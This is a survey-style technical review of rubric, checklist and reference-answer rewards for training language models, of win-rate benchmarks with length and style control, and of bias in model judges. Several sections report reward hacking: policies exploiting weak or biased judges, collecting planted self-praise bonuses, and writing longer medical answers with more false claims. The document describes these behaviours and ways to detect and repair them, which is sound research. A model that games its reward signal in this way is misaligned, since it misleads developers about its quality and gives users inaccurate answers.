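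A judge with no support is an easy baseline to beat, and rubrics had only a small advantage over a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric. Another experiment helps separate the effects of rubrics and reference answers. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained on ratings from an unsupported judge scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it used a rubric that a model had written without one. A rubric written from a reference answer raised the score to 35.9%. Either kind of support alone therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement achieved by combining them.

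GPT-4o mini both provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, using a rubric each time. A policy that had learned to get high scores from this judge when the judge was given a rubric would therefore have an advantage on the test. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but less open to this bias, because each question has one correct option.

### Checklists and scalar reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared a judge that used checklists with the same judge without them and with scalar reward models. They took 130,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each one. Training with checklists written this way produced a better policy than training with checklists written from the prompt alone.

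The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt. The large model scored each answer on each item 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. For items such as "does the text contain the word 'dense'?", the large model also wrote a short program to check the answer, because language models are unreliable at counting letters and finding words. The team kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on some item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

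InFoBench and FollowBench test how well a model meets explicit demands in a prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed model's. The AlpacaEval figures here are adjusted for answer length.

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
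| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The clearest result is that the judge worked better with a checklist than without one. Training with the judge alone made the policy worse on all four benchmarks. The claim in the paper's title is only partly right, because checklists did better than the reward model on explicit demands but worse on general requests, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. Checklists also take a lot of compute, with about four days on eight H100 GPUs needed to score all the answers.

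### Adding one criterion at a time

If a rubric is fixed, the policy learns to exploit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the small model Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a single criterion for each copy, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

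The team's method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones split the other half equally, so with five criteria, each earlier one gets 1/8. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy, compares rollouts in pairs on each criterion, and each rollout's reward is its share of wins, as in Liu and colleagues' pairwise training.

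Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained policy's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a model's judgment, because the policy had no opportunity to learn the annotators' quirks. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares the stories, the trained policy had a win rate of 73.9% against the starting model. A policy trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric reached 57.5%.

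Most of that difference came from the pairwise comparisons. Pairwise judging with a fixed rubric already gave a win rate of 69.6%, so adding criteria gradually contributed only about four points. Three other orders of the same criteria gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, a wider spread than that gain. On a second writing benchmark, their win rates ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%.

The pattern was different on HealthBench, where the fixed rubric improved the starting score by 8.3%, gradually adding criteria improved it by 13.4%, and adding pairwise judging as well brought the gain to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing a second answer, whereas the quality of a plot is easier to judge side by side.

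Motwani and colleagues' HealthBench rubric had 13 general criteria, the same for every prompt. It did slightly better than rubrics written for each prompt, which gave a gain of 13.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a generic list did worse. The results may be compatible, since Motwani and colleagues derived the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics.

### A good answer for comparison

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a reference answer but no rubric. They instructed the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it. Across 11 open models, this raised average agreement with human choices from 73.7% to 79.1%, and weaker judges generally gained more than stronger ones.

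The team then used such judges in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 prompts, for about $40. A smaller model learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five new answers to each prompt and judged them itself, comparing all ten pairs with the reference answer available. The team used DPO to train the model on the best and worst answers. The table compares this method with the same procedure without references, and with ArmoRM, a reward model fitted to preference data.

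| Stage | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitation | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM instead | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

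References added 5.6 and 4.9 points for Llama, and 4.9 and 2.3 points for Qwen. The last gain is no larger than the margin of error on each score, which is about two points. Imitating DeepSeek-V3 had a much greater effect than using references at the judging stage. The 60,000 answers from a much stronger model are another form of AI supervision, although Shi and colleagues say the method needs no outside human or AI feedback.

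Llama gained only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard when the references came from the weaker GPT-4o mini, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Both models gained substantially on coding and maths, where a reference may contain the right answer, but Qwen gained little on creative tasks.

### Replacing the judge with a check

References can also provide a reward that needs no judge during training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini pick out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the rollout and compares their order with that in the reference. For each key point, the score is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has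 more.

If the reference has the keywords "mentor", "course" and "sabbatical", in that order, a rollout that mentions the course, then the mentor, then the sabbatical scores 2/3. A rollout that gives the full sequence twice scores 3/6, so padding lowers the score. The program averages this content score with a style score from short programs that check features such as length and formatting.

Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the checks gave an average of 31.1 over five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, against 28.8 with a scalar reward model and 28.3 with a rubric judge. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5, so the advantage over imitation was small. The checks added under 1% to training time, compared with about 8% for the reward model. When the team rewarded the share of keywords present regardless of order, the average fell to 17.8, because the model wrote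 very long answers to include as many keywords as possible.

This method penalizes good answers that differ from the reference. If the reference mentions a mentor, a course and a sabbatical, a list of career ideas with none of these would get no points for content, however good it was. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and count the best match for each key point, but going from one reference to three raised the average by only 0.4.

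Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, instead changed the task to multiple choice. They rewarded the policy for picking the answer marked as better in a preference dataset, much as J1 trains a judge, but they wanted the policy itself to write better answers. A rule can check only that the policy's choice matches the label, which may itself be wrong.

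The policy also gets no practice at writing, and its answers became very short when the team trained it on these questions alone. The team therefore mixed in ordinary training with a scalar reward model, at a tenth of the weight. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks with the mixture, compared with 37.5 with reward-model training alone. Nearly half of this gain came from AlpacaEval. For a model of the same size that does not reason before answering, the average gain was 0.5, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 48.3 to 45.5.

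### Who writes the rubric

Most of these studies use a language model to write the rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% from rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. When different models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. A reference answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of rubric writer.

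*QUBRIC* (2026) has a model write each rubric by comparing a teacher's stronger answer with the policy's weaker one. Whatever the teacher did better and whatever content the two answers share become critical criteria. The comparison keeps the rubric focused on what the policy still lacks, but it may turn the teacher's habits into requirements.

Experts can write poor rubrics too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a request to "improve my Spanish". A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, even if the context shows that the person already speaks Spanish well. The project's rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate what the person wants, and why, before they write any criteria. They also avoid splitting criteria too finely, because finer criteria can give partial credit to a confidently wrong answer.

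### Policies that satisfy the judge but not the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways training with rubrics can go wrong. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and on science prompts, comparing a weak training judge (GPT-4o mini) with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

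Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share of this credit that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

The judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or was merely on the right topic. With the career rubric, for example, a judge might accept that "every idea" was about work when only three of the five were.

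In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge is the model that Gunjal and colleagues used for both their rewards and their tests, but these results don't mean that the gains they reported were illusory.

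### Policies that satisfy the rubric but not the reader

Even with a strong judge, training still produced answers that outside judges tended to prefer only when they had the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside judges to compare the trained policy's medical answers with the starting model's. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

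The rubrics help to explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted material had 8.6%. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Under these rubrics, the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The verdict against the trained policy comes only from models, since no people compared these answers, but the loss of accuracy would be hard to defend as a matter of taste.

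Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases to see when a policy would exploit them. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, Qwen3-4B learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, and sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

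Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On instruction-following prompts, the same bonus cut the score on a strict test from 31.7 to 23.7, while the Arena-Hard win rate hardly changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the decline. However, the planted bonus was large, and a policy might take longer to find a judge's natural biases.

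### Repairs

Some remedies change the training. In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues' policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the team added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission as a baseline, it raised the FictionBench win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered the win rate on the second writing benchmark from 61.1% to 55.4%.

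Another option is to stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being given it. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

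*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins, arguing that changing the training doesn't remove those defects. It also cites a benchmark by Qin and colleagues that tests rubrics with deceptive answers to impossible tasks.

The obvious way to fix a rubric that covers too few faults is to add more negative criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this next. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the negative criteria, or "pitfalls", from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, which was 37.2% either way. But about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics also rewards what an answer contains, so HealthBench was poorly suited to detecting the benefit of penalties.

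## Measuring progress by win rate and length-controlled win rate

HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians that a judge can grade answers against, but most requests have no such rubric. To measure whether training helped, researchers usually report a win rate against a fixed baseline model, as on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. These benchmarks replace human readers with a judge model, which may share preferences with the judge or reward model used to train the policy.

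### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compute a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple English prompts. In version 2.0, a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the policy's answer and the baseline's in random order and outputs a single token to indicate the better one. The program records the probability that the judge gave to the policy's answer, so a narrow preference may count as 0.6 of a win and a clear one as 0.95. The win rate is the average over all prompts, as a percentage. Identical answers count as half a win, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

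The standard error of a win rate is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI lists a model with a win rate of 71.8% and a standard error of 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so this model's interval runs from roughly 69% to 75%.

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a public website where people compare models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then does the site reveal the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). A ranking based on these votes is the usual human standard for checking automatic win rates.

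Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, picked 500 demanding prompts from the site. Their judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then reads the two answers being compared and gives one of five verdicts: a strong or slight preference for either answer, or a tie. It judges every pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) follows a common practice on Arena-Hard and counts each tie as half a win. A policy with 400 wins, 240 ties and 360 losses then has a win rate of (400 + 120)/1,000, or 52%. Li and colleagues instead penalise heavy losses more than narrow ones and fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. They get confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They resample the verdicts with replacement 100 times, recompute the score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

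With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about two points. Doubling the number of prompts helps more than judging each pair twice, because both verdicts on a pair concern the same two answers. Viswanathan and colleagues trained one policy with the checklist judge and another with the scalar reward model. The two policies were half a point apart on Arena-Hard, which is too little to rank them.

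### Why scores from different set-ups don't compare

The name of a benchmark does not fix the baseline or the judge. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the original settings:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
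| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% on the first version of AlpacaEval, where the baseline was the much weaker text-davinci-003. Its win rate was only 23.6% on version 2.0, even though the model was no worse, because the new baseline was far stronger. The judge had also changed.

Changing only the judge also changes the scores. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used three models to judge the same comparison against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% when it judged itself. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order.

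Rankings are less stable when the baseline changes. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared each resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline, which means that between 66% and 79% of pairs were in the human order. (Another table in the paper gives a somewhat narrower range, 0.37 to 0.56.)

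o3, the strongest model in the test, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. A typical pair of models got different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline and on 61% with o3-mini, which the benchmark uses as its baseline for hard prompts.

Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts are too few for comparing similar models, even with o3-mini as the baseline, when 61% of prompts separate the models. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, a test needs 617 such prompts, or 1,012 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

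Judges' preferences can also be circular, so policy A may beat the baseline more often than policy B does and still lose to B directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing a new training method head to head with the method it is meant to improve on. This is clearly the better way to test whether a judge's rewards outperform a scalar reward model's, though most training papers report a separate win rate for each method against GPT-4 Turbo or o3-mini.

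### Longer answers win more often

AlpacaEval's developers compared model judges with crowdworkers on about 650 prompts, using four workers for each. When one answer was noticeably longer, the workers preferred it 64% of the time, a GPT-4 judge 68% and a Llama 3 judge 79%. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the workers' majority choice 62.2% of the time. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other workers 65.7% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge agreed with the workers' majority 69.2% of the time.

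These figures don't show that the workers were wrong, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. But the developers also noticed that their workers tended to favour style over factual accuracy, and suspected that the way they collected the judgements partly caused this.

More recent votes show the same preference for longer answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model, then asked visitors to a website and a conference to compare the resulting models blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

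A scalar reward model fitted to such choices will learn to reward length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that length correlated strongly with reward in models fitted to three open preference datasets. It also found that RLHF with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting policy. Some of the greater helpfulness reported in early open RLHF work was therefore probably just longer answers. Later researchers tried to train reward models whose scores don't depend on length, for instance by having the model predict length separately.

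The same thing can happen when the training judge is a language model. If it tends to score the longer rollouts in a group higher, GRPO gives them positive advantages and the policy's answers get longer. If the evaluating judge has the same tendency, the win rate then rises whether or not the answers have become more useful.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues' remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For policy m, baseline b and prompt x, it predicts

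P(m wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the sum of three terms.

The first, θ_m − θ_b, is the policy's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every prompt.

The middle term represents length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by s, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gives 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gives 0.96, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference for this policy depends on length.

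In the last term, γ_x represents how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly the policy's results follow that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is weak at poetry will lose more often on poetry prompts regardless of answer length. This term lets the regression estimate the effect of length more precisely.

The program first estimates the difficulty of each prompt with a regression on all the models on the leaderboard. It then holds those estimates fixed and fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

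To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero, computes the probability of a win for each prompt, and averages:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the policy and the baseline turns a score of 36% into 64%.

In an invented example with three prompts, the policy's general advantage is −0.6, so it is weaker than the baseline. The value of φ is 0.8, and the prompt terms are +0.4, 0 and −0.4.

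| Prompt | Length difference, in standard deviations | Advantage plus prompt term | Length term | Win probability at actual length | Win probability at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | +2 | −0.6 | +0.77 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average | | | | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Adjusting for length lowers the win rate from about 45% to 36%. On the first two prompts, the policy wins more than half the time only because its answers are longer. On the third, its answer is shorter than the baseline's, so the adjustment raises its chance of winning.

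Real scores can move just as much. In March 2024, an open Mistral model trained using the reward model PairRM had a raw win rate of 34.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 30.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2%, which closed the 19-point gap between the two models. Across the leaderboard, the models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge biased towards long answers.

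### Does the adjusted score work better?

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. A good measure of a model shouldn't change much with such an instruction.

| Model and score | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
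| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

A one-line instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, more than most training methods do. After the length adjustment, the range was about 10 points. On average across the models tested, the adjustment cut the spread across the three instructions from 25% of the score to 10%. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when it was verbose instead of concise. The regression may have missed some bias, or Claude's detailed answers may really have been better.

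The adjustment also brought the ranking closer to the human one. On 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (Spearman's, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The gain is uncertain (p = 0.07), and both correlations are high partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Simpler corrections did slightly worse. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging the separate results for longer and shorter answers gave 0.95.

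### What the adjustment cannot do

A length-controlled win rate corrects only for length. A policy can still raise its score through bullet points, a confident tone or the judge's preference for text similar to its own. Answers with no useful content have also scored highly on such benchmarks, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that an entry built to expose this weakness tops the length-controlled list.

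The correction is also only as accurate as the fitted formula, which assumes that length has the same effect on every kind of prompt. Dubois and colleagues showed how to exploit this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed all the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. To limit this, they added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw one.

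The penalty probably has a drawback. If a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every prompt, the effects of length and quality can't be separated from the data. The penalty makes the regression attribute more of the wins to quality, so the length-controlled win rate may still partly reward a policy for being uniformly long-winded.

A harder problem is that useful detail makes answers longer. A list of career ideas with a first step for each is longer than a bare list, and most readers would find it more helpful. The regression doesn't distinguish this extra length from padding. It estimates how the judge would choose if both answers were equally long, but no one has written equal-length versions for the judge to compare.

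In Huang and colleagues' study, one agent's model had the lowest human rating and a median answer length of only 61 tokens. The agent then received the votes on its model's answers and trained the model further. The median answer grew to 508 tokens, and the model's rating rose by 172 points relative to a fixed reference model, even after a correction for length and formatting, so some of the extra words were evidently useful. Another agent's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

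### Style control

Style control extends the same idea to formatting. Li and colleagues add four features to Arena-Hard's Bradley–Terry model, following a method developed for Chatbot Arena. The features are an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. The probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

σ( r_A − r_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ )

where r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings, each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each w is a fitted weight. In Huang and colleagues' version, the difference is (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), which is then standardised. If A has 300 tokens and B has 100, this gives 200/400, or 0.5, before standardising. A style-controlled score uses only the ratings, as if all four differences were zero.

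Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style. Asking for more detail raised its raw score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8, so the adjustment removed the reward for verbosity. Asking for more Markdown formatting barely changed the raw score, from 44.5 to 44.9, but lowered the style-controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. Perhaps the formatted answers had worse content and the formatting hid it. The adjustment may also have subtracted more than the formatting had added, because style control fits one set of weights for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each.

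The weights are uncertain too. In Huang and colleagues' first round of human votes, list items had a weight of 0.29, bold text 0.22 and length 0.17. In the second round, length had the largest weight, 0.39, and bold text had none. The models had changed between rounds, but the website and the voting rules had not.

Li and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings of 20 models. The rank correlation was 0.949 when they controlled for style only in the human ranking, and 0.986 when they controlled for it in both. The two rankings therefore agree closely about which model is better once style is set aside, but this doesn't show which answers people prefer. In Huang and colleagues' second round, for example, the best agent-trained model and NVIDIA's own version of the same base model had almost equal style-controlled ratings. In direct comparisons, however, people preferred the NVIDIA model's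 answer 39 times and the agent-trained model's 18 times, with no winner in eight votes.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Small open models now do well against the old baselines. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Qwen3.5-9B won 78% of the time on AlpacaEval, 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 50% on Arena-Hard v2.0. These scores aren't comparable with the official leaderboards, which use other judges. But such high win rates for a model this small suggest that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 leave little room for stronger models to score higher. Both benchmarks can still separate small models, since scores within the Qwen3.5 family rose steadily with size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

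OpenAI is also retiring GPT-4o and older models, including those used as judges. Once the original judge is gone, nobody can reproduce a published score or add a comparable one. Lushtaku and colleagues' software therefore lets researchers use open models as judges and records every setting of a run.

Arena-Hard v2.0's original configuration uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. Papers also differ on style control. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) leaves it out so that its scores are comparable with those published for other models, while Liu and colleagues report results both with and without it. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. The site has also added harder categories. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one from November 2025 uses only the most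 expert-level 5.5% of prompts.

Newer checks against human votes have found weaker agreement than those of 2024. Lushtaku and colleagues had several judges compare 20 strong models on 100 English prompts per model. Most of the resulting rankings correlated with the human ranking at about 0.7 to 0.8, but the confidence intervals were very wide, from 0.29 to 0.92 for one judge. The judges agreed only slightly with individual human votes, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But people also disagree a lot about such close pairs. When the researchers labelled 200 pairs themselves, their own kappa was about 0.2.

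Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their average tau across baselines was 0.48, compared with 0.80 for Arena-Hard in 2024. Models near the top are now closer together and harder to rank correctly, so the lower tau doesn't necessarily mean that the judges have become worse.

Huang and colleagues' ten agent-trained models differed more in quality, and the automatic scores matched human ratings better for them. The correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for Arena-Hard v2.0 and 0.95 for WildBench, another benchmark of real user requests with a language model as judge. The median length of a model's answers correlated with the same ratings at 0.78. With only ten models, 0.78 and 0.85 are practically indistinguishable, so much of Arena-Hard's agreement with people in this test could come from a shared preference for longer answers.

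A possible successor, from Lushtaku and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with many models that already have human votes, and uses a judge's scores to estimate the rating a new model would get on Chatbot Arena. In a test on 20 models, the estimates were off by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make two evenly matched models look as if one beats the other 58% of the time. The method can place a new model roughly among existing ones, but many differences between training methods are smaller than this error.

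## Experiments on judge bias

The length adjustment uses regression to correct for one bias after the judging. Experiments on judges test for bias more directly, by changing something that should not affect the verdict, keeping the content the same, and counting how often the verdict changes.

The simplest test for judge bias swaps the order of two answers. Suppose a judge compares two lists of career ideas in both orders and picks the first one each time. One of its verdicts must be wrong, whichever list is better, so the test needs no human labels. But a judge can pass and still be inaccurate, for example by always picking the worse list.

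Lianmin Zheng and colleagues helped to popularise using language models as judges in 2023. According to *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), they found that GPT-4 agreed strongly with people, but they also found biases related to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it.

### Order of presentation

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept the summaries to about a tenth of each article's length, because longer summaries had won 74% of decided comparisons in an earlier round. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner each time. The table gives the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner.

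| Judge | Article before the summaries | Article after the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

In seven of these eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, it picked whichever came second in both orders on about 26% of pairs, and whichever came first on 7%. A judge's position bias therefore depends on the prompt's layout as well as the model.

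Lin Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges and found in 2025 that position bias varied with the judge, the task and the gap in quality between the answers. The Guardian summaries were very similar, which may explain the high rates, but a policy's rollouts for one prompt are often similar too.

Other measurements vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs, a small Qwen3 model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found little bias in judges that ranked five answers at once. An answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, where 20% would mean no bias.

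*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used open models from 2024 as judges and found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner on 55.4% of pairs. A judge that chose at random would change the winner on 50% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, the average for these judges, would change it on about 65% (0.778² + 0.222²). The observed rate was below 65%, so the content evidently affected the verdicts, but not by much.

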